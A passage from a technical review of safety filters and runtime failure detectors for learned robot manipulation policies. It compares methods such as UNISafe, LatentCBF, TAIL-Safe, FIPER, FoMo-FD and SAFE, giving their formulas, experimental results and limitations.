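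The third test used a real arm and an open bag of Skittles. The training data consisted of 1,000 runs of random motion, 150 successful lifts and 150 spills. Nakamura and colleagues then trained a deliberately bad diffusion policy on demonstrations that lifted the bag by its closed end, with the opening sealed so nothing fell out. With an open bag, this policy spilled Skittles in 11 of 15 runs. With the filter, it spilled them in 4 of 15, and three of those spills were a single Skittle. A well-trained policy spilled one Skittle in 15 runs both with and without the filter.

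The experimenters counted spills rather than completed lifts, so their results don't show whether the filtered policy could still complete the task. To test generalisation, they replayed one unsafe lift with other bags. The filter still prevented spills with green and purple Skittles bags and on a black tablecloth, but not with bags of classic or peanut M&Ms, which are stiffer. With the classic M&Ms, it began to intervene before the spill but failed to prevent it. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that the encoder recognises a bag of any colour, while the transition model has learned how only one kind of bag moves.

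### When the world model imagines the wrong future

A world model can also fail in a way that makes the filter too confident. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy describe a world model trained on data in which a simulated car never entered a certain forbidden region. When the model predicted a drive into that region, it generated images of the car jumping to a safe place elsewhere. A value function trained on such predictions rates the drive as safe.

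Their method, UNISafe, treats unfamiliar predictions as failures. It trains several networks to predict the next latent state, each as a normal distribution $p_k$, and measures how much they disagree:

$$u = H\Big(\tfrac{1}{K}\sum_{k} p_k\Big) - \tfrac{1}{K}\sum_{k} H(p_k),$$

where $H$ is an entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. If the outcome is merely noisy, all $K$ networks predict the same wide distribution and the two terms cancel. If the networks lack data, they tend to predict different outcomes. The mixture is then much wider than its members, and $u$ is large. This lack of knowledge is called *epistemic uncertainty*.

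The filter applies the reachability computation to a new margin, $\min\{\ell(z),\ \kappa(\varepsilon-u)\}$, where κ is a positive scaling constant. The margin is negative if the classifier predicts a failure or if $u$ exceeds the threshold ε. The safety policy therefore learns actions that keep the robot out of situations where reaching a visible failure or unfamiliar conditions would be inevitable, whereas a detector that only flags unfamiliar images provides no such actions.

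Seo and colleagues set ε by conformal prediction on recorded runs not used to train the networks. For a new run drawn from the same distribution as the training data, this ensures with a chosen probability that the filter treats at most a small share of the transitions as unfamiliar. The bound limits false alarms, but it doesn't limit how many unfamiliar transitions the filter misses, and those misses can lead to a spill.

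UNISafe's performance depends heavily on the threshold. In a test with no failures in the training data, it correctly classified 95 per cent of the unsafe states and 93 per cent of the safe ones. Raising the threshold by 0.3 reduced the figure for unsafe states to 43 per cent.

In a harder simulation, an arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three while the top block stayed on the bottom one. The table gives results from 1,000 starting positions. The last row replaces $u$ with a measure that does not separate lack of knowledge from noise.

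| Filter | Safe success | Failure | Neither | Filter active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Latent safety filter | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7.2% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 37.7% |
| UNISafe, total uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% | 50.9% |

UNISafe allowed a third fewer failures than the original filter but was active about five times as often. The version in the last row had slightly fewer failures but left many more runs unfinished. Even the best filters allowed a failure in about one run in five.

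Seo and colleagues used UNISafe on a real robot arm playing Jenga, where the tower collapsed in 90 of the 720 training runs. When they replayed 50 action sequences that had toppled the tower, fewer toppled it again with UNISafe than with the original filter. They caution that the model can be wrong about a transition that counts as familiar. The networks that measure the disagreement are also separate from the world model, so they may agree on a prediction that the world model gets wrong.

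### From stalled runs to completed lifts

The latent filter switches abruptly between the nominal policy and the safety policy. A control barrier function would correct the action gradually, and a smooth value function can serve as one. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) explains why the learned value function must be changed before it can do so.

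This happens because a person labels frames as failed or not failed, without recording how close the non-failed frames came to failure. The classifier therefore learns a function that jumps at the boundary between the two classes and is nearly flat elsewhere. The value function becomes flat as well, so almost every action receives the same high score until failure is close.

A theorem connects the two. A function's *Lipschitz constant* is the steepest slope it has anywhere. If $L_\ell$ is this constant for the margin function and $L_f$ for the dynamics, the constant of the value function satisfies

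$$L_V \le L_\ell \cdot \max\Big\{1,\ \frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma L_f}\Big\}, \qquad \text{provided that } \gamma L_f < 1.$$

Under the theorem's condition, a smooth margin ensures a smooth value function. The theorem gives only an upper bound, so it does not show that a smooth value function requires a smooth margin. When γ is close to 1, the condition holds only for systems in which nearby states hardly move apart from one step to the next, which excludes a block about to topple.

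To address this, LatentCBF uses the same labels but adds a training penalty. The penalty pushes the slope of $\ell$ towards a fixed value along straight lines between safe and failed latent states, so $\ell$ changes gradually between them.

Another problem is that the value function learns from the safety policy's own actions, which may never include grasping the bag, but at run time the filter must evaluate actions from a policy that does grasp it. LatentCBF therefore takes half of its training runs from a task-oriented policy. This improves the estimates, but engineers may have to retrain the filter when they change the policy, so it loses some of the independence that made filters attractive for learned policies.

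The filter then looks for the action closest to the nominal one that satisfies

$$Q(z,a) - \varepsilon \ \ge\ \alpha\,\big(Q(z,a_{\text{safe}}) - \varepsilon\big),$$

where $Q(z,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in state $z$, and $a_{\text{safe}}$ is the safety policy's action. With α = 0.85 and ε = 0.05, if the safest action scores 1.0, the filter permits any action that scores about 0.86 or more. This is no longer a quadratic program, so the filter samples actions around both policies and keeps the best permitted one. Scoring 7,600 candidates took about 10 milliseconds.

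The experimenters used the Skittles again, this time with a diffusion policy trained on both good and bad lifts. They ran each filter 20 times from each of three starting positions and also counted completed lifts, which they had not done before.

| Filter | Spilled | Stalled | Lifted safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Switching | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Barrier, no slope penalty | 0% | 62% | 38% |
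| LatentCBF | 0% | 20% | 80% |

With the switching filter, the policy stalled instead of spilling, so it completed no more tasks than it did without the filter. A barrier filter without the slope penalty did no better. LatentCBF guided the policy to a better grasp in many of these runs. All of LatentCBF's stalls came from one starting position, where the filter sometimes pushed the policy into situations unlike its demonstrations. Römer and colleagues observed the same distribution shift with ordinary barrier filters.

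### A threshold that changes during the run

All these filters switch to the safety policy at a threshold that engineers choose in advance, but a learned safety value can be too high in one region and too low in another. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) presents adaptive conformal filtering (ACoFi), which adjusts the switching criterion while the system runs. ACoFi estimates a range of possible safety values for the nominal policy's action instead of a single number, and switches to the safety policy when that range suggests the action might be unsafe.

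The method uses adaptive conformal inference, a statistical technique that generally widens its ranges after a value falls outside them and narrows them while values stay inside. It usually guarantees only the long-run frequency of misses, so a miss can still occur at the worst moment. Huriot and colleagues therefore call their guarantee soft rather than hard.

In simulations of a car and a Safety Gymnasium environment (a standard test for safe reinforcement learning), ACoFi had fewer safety violations than a filter with a fixed threshold, especially in out-of-distribution scenarios. It also reached higher learned safety values, but this is weaker evidence because the learned function that computes them may be wrong.

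### Keeping the policy where it succeeds

Latent filters need recordings of the failures that they are meant to prevent. A robot can safely spill sweets 150 times to provide them, but spilling acid would be too dangerous. *TAIL-Safe* (Ahmed and Begum, 2026) produces the failures in a simulator instead. It reconstructs the workspace from about 100 photographs using *Gaussian splatting*, which represents a scene as a cloud of small coloured blobs that a computer can render from any viewpoint. This takes about 20 minutes. It then runs the policy in the reconstruction with objects moved by up to 5 centimetres and rotated by up to 30 degrees. About 40 per cent of the roughly 500 runs per task fail.

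The goal also differs from that of the latent filters. TAIL-Safe calls a state and action safe if the policy will complete its task from there, so it mainly guards against task failure rather than constraint violations. A score $h(s,a)$ combines three criteria: whether the target object is in view, whether the image resembles the demonstrations, and whether the gripper is well placed for a grasp. A small network changes their weights during the run, because the gripper inevitably blocks the view when it closes on the object. The long-term score is

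$$Q(s_t,a_t) = \min\big\{\,h(s_t,a_t),\ \gamma\, Q\big(s_{t+1},\pi(s_{t+1})\big)\big\},$$

where π is the nominal policy. Reachability takes a maximum over actions at this point, so a non-negative value there means that some controller could avoid failure. Here it means that this particular policy is expected to succeed.

If $Q$ is negative, TAIL-Safe adjusts the action in up to ten small steps, each in the direction that raises $Q$ fastest, and stops once $Q$ is no longer negative. This requires $Q$ to have a useful slope, so training makes $Q$ highest at successful actions and lower around them, and the network's construction limits its Lipschitz constant to 2.5. In an ablation starting from 200 unsafe states, recovery succeeded in 20 per cent of cases without either measure, 35 per cent with only the Lipschitz limit and 100 per cent with both.

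Ahmed and Begum also trained an ordinary safe-or-unsafe classifier as a barrier function. It detected unsafe states well, but its slope was almost zero in 97.4 per cent of them, and recovery succeeded only 6.9 per cent of the time. This supports the diagnosis behind LatentCBF, though the exact recovery figure is weaker evidence because Ahmed and Begum judged success with their own $Q$-function.

With TAIL-Safe, a real robot arm succeeded in all 50 runs of each of two tasks when objects were displaced within the same limits as in training. Without it, the arm succeeded in 20 to 25 per cent of runs. Ahmed and Begum found the predictions unreliable beyond those limits. The 25 per cent figure cannot be exact, because 25 per cent of 50 runs is 12.5. The paper also gives the warning time before a failure as 410 milliseconds in one place and 23 milliseconds, which is less than one control step,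 in another.

*To Do or Not to Do* (Ahmed, Akash and Begum, 2026) uses a simpler set, made up of the gripper poses from which the goal is visible and the policy's own image encoder produces features similar to those from the demonstrations. A recovery controller keeps the gripper inside this set with a barrier-style quadratic program. The printed constraint is probably a misprint, because it limits how fast the score may rise, whereas a barrier has to limit how fast it may fall. On a real arm in an uncluttered scene, recovery raised the success rate of one diffusion-based policy from 55–62 per cent to 85–87 per cent.

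### What the invariance claims assume

*To Do or Not to Do* claims an "execution guarantee", meaning that the policy will eventually reach the goal as long as the robot stays in the set. The argument relies on Nagumo's theorem, which requires that at every point on the set's boundary, some control keeps the system from leaving. To meet this requirement, Ahmed and colleagues assume that the robot can move in any direction at any time and that nothing blocks the camera's view that didn't also block it in the demonstrations.

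This is reasonable for the pose of a slow gripper away from its joint limits. But the state consists only of that pose. The theorem can guarantee that the gripper stays where it has a good view of a cup, but it doesn't cover whether the cup is tipping over.

A policy can also stay in the set without making progress. It can have a clear, familiar view of its target and hover above it until time runs out. It is an assumption that a policy will succeed when its target is visible and recognisable, and the real arm's failures in more than one run in ten suggest that this does not always hold. The formal definition is weaker and guarantees only the policy's maximum attainable success rate.

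TAIL-Safe relies on different assumptions. If $Q$ were exact, the policy deterministic and the world undisturbed, the recursion would keep a non-negative $Q$ non-negative at every later step. After one successful correction, the policy would then stay in the safe set by itself for the rest of the run. None of this is certain with a learned $Q$, so Ahmed and Begum call the set an "empirical safe set". They also describe the slope of $Q$ as a stand-in for the true direction of increasing safety, which they cannot compute without the dynamics.

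The Lipschitz limit does not close this gap, because it constrains only how quickly the network's output changes. If the network outputs 0.3 for some state and action, a limit of 2.5 means that its output stays positive within a distance of 0.12. Actual success can change abruptly, for example when a gripper closes one millimetre short of an object. Ahmed and Begum argue that a point between two safe ones is probably safe as well, but this argument fails because the point between them can be unsafe, just as the average of two demonstrations can hit an obstacle that lies between them.

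### What remains of the guarantee

If the learned value differed from the true one by at most $e$ in every situation the robot can reach, a filter that switches at $e$ instead of zero would never approve an action that makes failure unavoidable. The original guarantee would hold again if the safety policy also achieved the true value. Some of the filters above switch at positive values, such as 0.3 for the Skittles, but nobody has shown that the error stays below these thresholds. Tests measure errors on data that resemble the training set, but the largest errors are likely to occur where data are scarce.

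Nakamura and colleagues note that even a perfect solution of the latent problem would provide assurance only with respect to the data used to train the world model and the classifier. If the encoder maps a full bag and a half-empty one to the same latent state, both receive the same value, however accurately the algorithm computes it. Nakamura and colleagues also state that their implementation has no formal assurances, and LatentCBF has none either. UNISafe's probability bound covers only the detection of familiar transitions, not the behaviour of the whole filter.

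Engineers can still test the complete system. LatentCBF had no spills in 60 runs, but at 95 per cent confidence, the true spill rate could still be almost 5 per cent for the same mix of starting positions. Showing that the rate is below 1 per cent would take about 300 consecutive runs without a spill. The result would hold only for similar conditions, and even a stiffer bag would require new tests.

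## Failure detectors that need no examples of failure

Latent safety filters learn from recordings of the failures they have to prevent, but many runtime monitors detect task failures without such recordings. These monitors learn what successful runs look like and raise an alarm when the current run departs from that pattern.

### Why engineers train on successes alone

Deliberately producing failures to train a detector can damage the robot or injure people nearby, and someone has to label every recording. Even a large collection would miss some kinds of failure. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) shows six ways one trained policy failed to put a square on a peg. The square slipped out of the gripper early or late, landed on the peg at one of several wrong angles, or never left the table. A classifier trained on some of these failures may not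 recognise the others. Successful runs are easier to get, because imitation learning already starts from successful demonstrations.

These detectors score the latest observations, the proposed actions or both. Their thresholds come from successful runs of the policy, usually through a form of conformal prediction that can let the threshold vary over the run. They differ mainly in how they compute the score, which determines which failures they miss.

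### Unfamiliar observations

FAIL-Detect, the method of Xu and colleagues, scores how unfamiliar the robot's current observation is. Its input is the policy's image features and the robot's own state over the two latest steps. A flow-matching model learns to connect such observations with random noise, much as a flow-matching policy connects motions with noise. At run time, the detector follows the flow from the observation $O_t$ to a point $Z(O_t)$ in the noise space and computes

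$$s(O_t) = \lVert Z(O_t) \rVert^2 .$$

If the observation resembles those from successful runs, $Z$ looks like a draw from a standard normal distribution. With 64 numbers in $Z$, the score then averages about 64, with a standard deviation of about 11. An unfamiliar observation tends to be further from the origin, so a score of 150 would be very suspicious.

Xu and colleagues call this score logpZO. They prefer it to the probability density of the observation itself, because computing that density requires an integral along the flow that is hard to estimate for high-dimensional observations. They compared nine scores on simulated and real robots, and logpZO performed best.

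The score does not use the policy's actions. If the policy samples a bad action when given a familiar image, the score stays low until the consequences become visible. It can also miss a fault that is visible only in how the images change. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (Huang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) later tested logpZO on a surgical robot whose cameras froze. A frozen camera repeats an ordinary image, and logpZO detected one of ten such failures from the wrist camera and none from the fixed one. It also missed all 20 runs in which a constant error pushed a gripper sideways while it carried a ring.

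A detector can also make the opposite mistake and raise an alarm in a run that would have succeeded. In one of Xu and colleagues' experiments, a robot that had learned to clean up spills with white and grey towels was given a green one. In another, a towel started out crumpled beside a blue spatula. Neither scene was in the training data, but the robot could still complete the task.

### Action chunks that contradict each other

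Suppose a policy predicts actions in chunks of 16 and executes eight before predicting the next chunk. The last eight actions of one chunk cover the same moments as the first eight of the next. If the first chunk would move the robot toward a cup's handle and the second toward its rim, the policy may be about to fail.

Sentinel, a monitor from 2024 that forms a chapter of Agia's dissertation, uses this overlap. At every query it samples many chunks, which gives one set of actions $a$ from the earlier query and another set $b$ from the later one for the same moments. Its score, statistical temporal action consistency (STAC), measures how much the two sets differ, using the maximum mean discrepancy:

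$$\text{MMD}^2 = \overline{k(a,a')} + \overline{k(b,b')} - 2\,\overline{k(a,b)} .$$

Here $k$ is the similarity between two actions, which equals 1 when they are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The bars denote averages over pairs. The result is near zero if the two sets overlap. STAC adds up these values over the run.

A policy can also stall while its successive chunks agree, which keeps STAC low. Sentinel therefore adds a vision-language model that checks the camera images for progress on the task.

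STAC also has trouble when a task allows several routes. Suppose half the sampled chunks take the gripper to the left of a bottle and half to the right. The arm moves slightly left, and at the next query all samples go left. The two sets now differ sharply, although the policy has only settled on one of two good routes. In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) found that STAC flagged only 9 per cent of failed runs in a sorting task and 35 per cent in a stacking task, both of which allow several strategies. Successful runs contain the same sharp differences, which probably raises the threshold and makes STAC miss real inconsistencies.

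Adding up the scores over the whole run creates another problem, because failed runs usually last longer and so reach a high total even if no single moment is unusual. Römer and colleagues found that using the running total can improve accuracy but makes alarms come much later.

### FIPER: unfamiliar and undecided

Römer and colleagues' own detector, FIPER, raises an alarm only if the observations are unfamiliar and the policy's actions are also uncertain.

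For the observations, it uses *random network distillation*. A network $g$ with random weights turns each observation into a list of numbers, and nobody ever trains it. A second network $f_\theta$ learns to reproduce these numbers on successful runs. The score is the remaining error,

$$s_{\text{RND}}(O_t) = \lVert f_\theta(O_t) - g(O_t) \rVert .$$

The second network has learned to match the first only on familiar observations, so the error tends to grow on unfamiliar ones. Both networks receive the output of the policy's image encoder instead of the raw image. The encoder tends to discard details that do not affect the policy's actions, and the detector worked much better with the encoder's output than with raw images.

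For the actions, FIPER samples $B$ chunks from the policy and converts them into gripper positions. For each future step $i$, it divides space into cells of a fixed size and calculates the share $p_c^i$ of samples in each cell $c$. The *action-chunk entropy* is

$$s_{\text{ACE}} = -\sum_{i=0}^{H-1} \sum_{c} p_c^i \log_2 p_c^i .$$

The bottle example shows why Römer and colleagues chose entropy over variance. We can sort 32 samples at one future step into cells 2 centimetres wide by their sideways position. If 16 samples pass 10 centimetres to the left of the bottle's centre and 16 pass 10 centimetres to the right, the variance is 100 cm². The entropy is 1 bit because the samples occupy two cells equally. If the samples are instead spread evenly from 8 centimetres left to 8 centimetres right, the variance falls to about 23 cm², but the entropy rises to 3 bits because the samples fill eight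 cells.

Variance would thus rate the first policy as more uncertain, even though it has two clear routes and the second policy sends some samples straight into the bottle. Entropy also avoids the problem STAC has when the policy settles on a route, because entropy only falls from 1 bit to 0. But entropy is also 0 when all 32 samples reach for the same wrong object. If the demonstrations vary a lot, successful runs have high entropy too, which raises the threshold and can hide failures.

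A single unusual moment is often harmless, so FIPER adds up each score over a sliding window of recent queries:

$$\eta_O(t) = \sum_{k=0}^{w_O-1} s_{\text{RND}}(O_{t-kh}), \qquad \eta_A(t) = \sum_{k=0}^{w_A-1} s_{\text{ACE}}(A_{t-kh}),$$

where $h$ is the number of actions executed between queries and $w_O$ and $w_A$ are the window lengths. It raises an alarm when $\eta_O$ and $\eta_A$ exceed their respective thresholds at the same query.

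Römer and colleagues tested FIPER on three simulated tasks and two real ones, changing objects or starting positions in many of the runs to provoke failures. In the table, balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failed runs flagged and the share of successful runs not flagged. Detection time is when the first alarm occurs in correctly flagged runs, as a share of the maximum run length.

| Task | Test runs | Failed runs flagged | False-positive rate | Balanced accuracy | Detection time |
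|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push blocks into matching boxes | 400 | 75% | 43% | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| Stack blocks | 800 | 84% | 38% | 0.73 | 0.28 |
| Push a T-shaped object into place | 300 | 98% | 56% | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| Fold a rope into a pretzel (real) | 20 | 100% | 30% | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| Push a chair under a table (real) | 20 | 100% | 7% | 0.96 | 0.27 |
| Average | | 92% | 35% | 0.78 | 0.30 |

On average, logpZO had an accuracy of 0.69 and a detection time of 0.35, while STAC had 0.68 and 0.42. FIPER was more accurate overall and detected failures earlier than both. However, it raised an alarm in 35 per cent of successful runs, about twice as many as logpZO (16 per cent) and STAC (17 per cent). A warehouse operator who has to inspect the robot after every alarm might prefer logpZO or STAC.

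These figures are somewhat optimistic for all the methods, because Römer and colleagues chose each method's window length and threshold type using its results on the same tests. FIPER's best windows were 25 and 50 queries long. A chair run lasts at most 22 queries, so on that task FIPER adds up its scores over the whole run, as STAC does. The detection times do not show when each failure began, so an alarm a third of the way through a run may come after the mistake.

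### Outcomes that do not follow from the actions

Unlike these scores, a world model can be used to check whether the robot's commands have their normal effect, because it learns what usually follows from an action. Huang and colleagues built a failure detector that uses one, FoMo-FD, for surgical robots. Its world model receives the next four commanded actions and compressed versions of four recent images, and learns from successful demonstrations which images can follow.

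FoMo-FD uses the logpZO idea to score the recorded camera image. It follows the flow from that image back to noise under the given history and commands, and the score is the distance of the result from the origin. Any outcome that is plausible under the model should receive a low score. Several outcomes can be normal after the same commands, and a score based on the difference between the predicted image and the real one would penalise all those that differ from the single prediction.

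The tests covered two simulated tasks (picking up a needle and placing a ring over a post) and two tasks on a real robot with synthetic tissue (retracting tissue and inserting a shunt, a small tube). They included 320 failed runs with 20 kinds of failure and 80 successful runs. The table gives results for the wrist camera, except for action entropy, which does not depend on the view. All detectors except the vision-language model used thresholds set from 19 successful runs per task.

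| Score | Failed runs detected | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| FoMo-FD | 95.6% | 2.5% |
| FoMo-FD without the commanded actions | 83.4% | 3.8% |
| logpZO | 61.9% | 2.5% |
| Random network distillation | 42.2% | 2.5% |
| Action-chunk entropy | 29.4% | 0% |
| Prediction error of the same world model | 19.7% | 7.5% |
| Vision-language model | 17.8% | 16.2% |
| Uncertainty of the same world model | 4.1% | 0% |

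FoMo-FD detected nine of the ten frozen-camera runs with the commands as input and two without them. The commands matter here because an unchanged image is normal when the command is to stay still, but not when it is to move.

The camera's position matters even more. Using the fixed camera, FoMo-FD detected only 46.2 per cent of failures, with no false alarms. It missed all 20 dropped rings, for example, whereas it detected 19 of them using the wrist camera. The fixed camera shows the tip of the instrument from further away, so a loose grip is hard to see.

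A scene that is wrong from the start can also look like a normal continuation of what came before. With the fixed camera, FoMo-FD detected 3 of the 20 failures in which the needle began in an unfamiliar position, while logpZO detected 19. Triggering an alarm when either score crossed its threshold raised the overall detection rate for this camera to 64.1 per cent, still without a false alarm.

The 2.5 per cent false-positive rate comes from two runs out of 80, so the true rate could be almost 9 per cent. Huang and colleagues caused 230 of the 320 failures deliberately. Using the wrist camera, FoMo-FD detected 98.7 per cent of these and 87.8 per cent of the natural ones, and the lower figure is probably the better guide to ordinary use. A run counted as detected only if an alarm came at or after the failure onset, and the average delay was 0.98 seconds. The experiment therefore shows that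 FoMo-FD detects failures quickly, but not that it predicts them.

### Judging the outcome from a recording

A vision-language model can also judge a run from only the instruction and the images, without access to the policy or training on the task. It may detect that a robot is doing the wrong thing even when it moves smoothly. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested how reliable such judgements are. It gave 13 detectors recordings of 2,197 finished attempts from 14 public sources and asked whether each attempt had succeeded. About three quarters of the failures had occurred naturally.

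The best detector, Google's general-purpose model Gemini 3 Flash, reached an average balanced accuracy of 0.77, so it misjudged roughly one attempt in four. The five detectors trained specifically to recognise robot failures did worse than every general-purpose model except the smallest. They also did worse than the models they were built from, which suggests they learned the peculiarities of one data set.

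The errors depended mainly on what the models had to see. The models did well when success meant that an object had visibly moved to the right place. In one collection of assembly tasks, where success can depend on whether a part is fully inserted, no model scored above 0.60, where chance is 0.50. When the evidence was ambiguous, the models tended to call the attempt a success. More reasoning did not help, and wrong answers tended to come with longer reasoning than right ones.

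Cropping the images to the decisive region raised the best model's score by 2.3 points on average, and from 0.57 to 0.59 on the assembly tasks. A majority vote of the three strongest models scored 0.55 on those tasks, so their errors do not cancel out. Force sensors might help more. Four of the sources recorded force or sound, but none of the detectors received these signals.

Navasardyan and colleagues did not test whether the models can anticipate failures. A model that judges outcomes from images will probably detect failures late, because the evidence it needs is often the failure itself. Before a peg jams, the images may show only an arm approaching a hole. The policy's sampled actions may already disagree, but a model that gets only the images has no access to them. In the surgical tests, Huang and colleagues gave a vision-language model one image per second during the run. With images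 from the wrist camera, it missed more than four fifths of the failures. For the failures that both methods detected, FoMo-FD raised its alarm earlier on average.

### Novelty is not failure

The main objection to detectors trained on successes is that they detect unfamiliar situations, many of which a good policy can handle. FIPER's simulated tests allow a rough estimate of how much this matters. In the sorting task, the policy succeeded in 89 per cent of 100 runs with the original set-up and in 57 per cent of 300 runs with altered blocks or boxes. A detector that raised an alarm in every altered run and in no other would flag 92 per cent of the failures, but also 66 per cent of the successes, for a balanced accuracy of 0.63. The same calculation gives 0.59 for stacking and 0.56 for the T-shaped object. Even a detector that recognised altered scenes perfectly would be less accurate than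 FIPER on all three tasks, though only slightly on sorting.

Novelty that appears during the run is more informative. A dropped block puts the robot in a situation that successful runs rarely contain. This may be why random network distillation alone reached 0.70 on stacking, compared with 0.59 for recognising altered scenes. But a dropped block can be detected only after the mistake has happened.

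FIPER addresses the objection by raising an alarm only when both scores cross their thresholds. If a policy can handle a green towel, its sampled actions should still agree, so the entropy stays low and prevents a false alarm. Römer and colleagues compared this rule with one that raises an alarm when either score crosses its threshold. With the same type of threshold, the either-score rule flagged every failed run but also 95 per cent of the successful ones. Requiring both scores flagged 92 per cent of failed runs and 35 per cent of successful ones.

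Entropy alone also flagged 92 per cent of failed runs, with a false-positive rate of 44 per cent. Adding the novelty score lowered that rate by at most three points on each simulated task, and by 33 points on the chair task, which had only about 13 successful test runs. The evidence that the two signals work better together is therefore weaker than the averages suggest.

The rule also misses any failure that triggers only one of the signals. Huang and colleagues tested the two scores separately, without FIPER's sliding windows. When the robot gripped the needle insecurely, entropy detected all 20 failures, but the novelty score from the wrist camera detected only one. In the tissue task, the novelty score detected 38 of 40 failures and entropy detected none. With these thresholds, requiring both would have detected at most one of the 20 insecure grips and none of the tissue failures. Entropy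 missed the tissue failures partly because of its threshold. It detected 80 per cent of them when Huang and colleagues chose the threshold in hindsight to allow 5 per cent false alarms.

Some failures trigger neither signal. When the needle slipped in the gripper, both scores missed the failure in all 20 runs, while FoMo-FD detected it every time from the wrist camera. The images still looked ordinary and the policy's actions still agreed, but the needle was no longer moving as the commands implied.

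Römer and colleagues suggest raising an alarm on either signal when a failure could injure someone. In their tests, the best version of this rule flagged 93 per cent of failed runs, only slightly more than the rule requiring both signals. Its average detection time was 0.20 instead of 0.30, but its false-positive rate was 57 per cent instead of 35. In the tissue task, the same rule would have detected at least 38 of the 40 failures with only one false alarm in 20 successful runs.

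## Failure detectors trained on failed runs

Detectors can learn from labeled recordings of failures which unusual situations end badly. These detectors differ mainly in how precise the labels are and which signals the network receives.

### Learning from a supervisor's interventions

*Model-Based Runtime Monitoring with Interactive Imitation Learning* (Liu, Dass et al., 2023) took its labels from a person who watched a robot arm and stepped in when it seemed about to make a mistake. The states just before each intervention served as examples of imminent failure, so collecting them did not require the robot to fail.

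The policy, a world model and a failure classifier share one latent space. At each moment, the monitor runs the policy inside the world model to generate 200 possible futures, each ten steps long. It signals for help if these futures lie too far from the demonstrations or if the classifier predicts failure for five of the last ten states.

After three rounds of deployment and retraining, the robot and its human helper together succeeded in 100 and 98.7 per cent of runs on two simulated tasks, and in 92.5 and 82.9 per cent on two real ones. With ThriftyDAgger, which requests help when several policies disagree or a learned risk estimate is high, the rates on the same tasks were 88.1, 77.5, 57.5 and 70 per cent. These figures also reflect the quality of the retrained policies. A more direct test compared the time steps flagged by each monitor with those flagged by a human supervisor. For the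 first method, steps flagged by both the monitor and the supervisor made up only 21 to 32 per cent of the steps flagged by either, which was still better than ThriftyDAgger's 4 to 20 per cent.

The method needs a person to watch every run in the first round. Only one person supervised each task, so the classifier may have learned that person's level of caution. A VLA that performs many different tasks would need far more supervision.

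### SAFE: one label per run

*SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) trains one detector for many tasks and requires only a record of whether each run succeeded. The detector's input is the long vector of numbers that the VLA computes in its final layer and then converts into actions. When Gu and colleagues plotted these vectors for a VLA called π0-FAST, those from failing runs gathered in one region, even across different tasks. In one run, the vector moved into that region when the robot dropped a pot.

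At every query, SAFE combines the VLA's internal features into one vector $e_t$ and feeds it to a small network. One version, SAFE-MLP, uses a feed-forward network $g$ and adds up its outputs over the run:

$$s_t = \sum_{\tau=1}^{t} \sigma\big(g(e_\tau)\big),$$

where σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The other version, SAFE-LSTM, uses a recurrent network, which carries information from earlier steps forward, and outputs a score between 0 and 1. Conformal prediction on successful runs again sets the alarm threshold.

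SAFE-MLP trains by minimising

$$L = \sum_i \Big[\, y_i \sum_t \big(t - s_t^{(i)}\big) + (1-y_i)\sum_t s_t^{(i)} \Big],$$

where $y_i$ is 1 if run $i$ failed and 0 if it succeeded. The loss pushes the score towards its maximum, $t$, at every step of a failed run and towards zero at every step of a successful one.

The simulated tests used OpenVLA, π0 and π0-FAST on LIBERO-10, a set of ten long tasks. They also used a reproduction of π0 on the SimplerEnv benchmark. On LIBERO-10, the detector trained on seven randomly chosen tasks, and the other three served as unseen tasks. The table gives the average ROC-AUC, which is the chance that the detector scores a random failed run higher than a random successful one. Guessing gives 50 per cent.

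| Detector | Seen tasks | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE-MLP | 81.4% | 78.0% |
| SAFE-LSTM | 82.3% | 77.0% |
| Distance to nearest recorded vectors | 81.3% | 73.9% |
| logpZO | 79.7% | 71.0% |
| Random network distillation | 74.6% | 66.0% |
| Spread of ten sampled actions | 71.3% | 70.8% |

On seen tasks, SAFE was hardly better than measuring the distance to recorded vectors. Its advantage on unseen tasks came from the tests with OpenVLA and those in SimplerEnv. With π0 on LIBERO-10, SAFE-MLP scored 73.3 per cent on unseen tasks, below the 75.2 per cent achieved by measuring the spread of sampled actions. With π0-FAST, STAC did slightly better than SAFE.

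### The normal beginning of a failed run

If a robot carries a pot correctly for 40 steps and then drops it, SAFE's training treats those 40 steps as failure too. In *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, Park, Li and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2, a general-purpose model, mark when failure began in videos of failed LIBERO-10 runs. On average, GPT-5.2 placed the onset 40 per cent of the way through the run for OpenVLA and 48 per cent for π0. Human raters agreed with 91 per cent of the marks they checked, but they saw the model's answer first, which may have influenced them.

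In SAFE-MLP, these normal steps count even more than their number suggests. Each output of $g$ enters the score at its own step and at every later one, so the loss for a failed run of $T$ steps equals

$$\sum_{\tau=1}^{T} (T-\tau+1)\big(1-\sigma(g(e_\tau))\big).$$

The first step therefore has $T$ times the weight of the last. In a run of 100 steps that goes wrong at step 41, the 40 normal steps have 64 per cent of the total weight.

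Such labels are wrong if the score should show that a mistake has already happened, but if it should give the probability that the run will fail, the eventual outcome is the right training target even at the start of the run. Suppose 30 per cent of runs with a certain kind of beginning fail. With enough data, SAFE-LSTM would learn to output 0.3 for that beginning, which is a correct forecast. With a few hundred runs, it may instead learn details that happened to be present in the beginnings of failed runs.

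### Hide-and-Seek: finding the telling segment

Hide-and-Seek, the detector by Park and colleagues, also uses one label per run and a VLA's internal features, but it does not require a high score throughout a failed run. For each pair of a failed and a successful run, it compares only their highest scores:

$$L_{\text{inter}} = \max\Big(0,\ m_r - \max_t s_t^{\text{fail}} + \max_t s_t^{\text{succ}}\Big).$$

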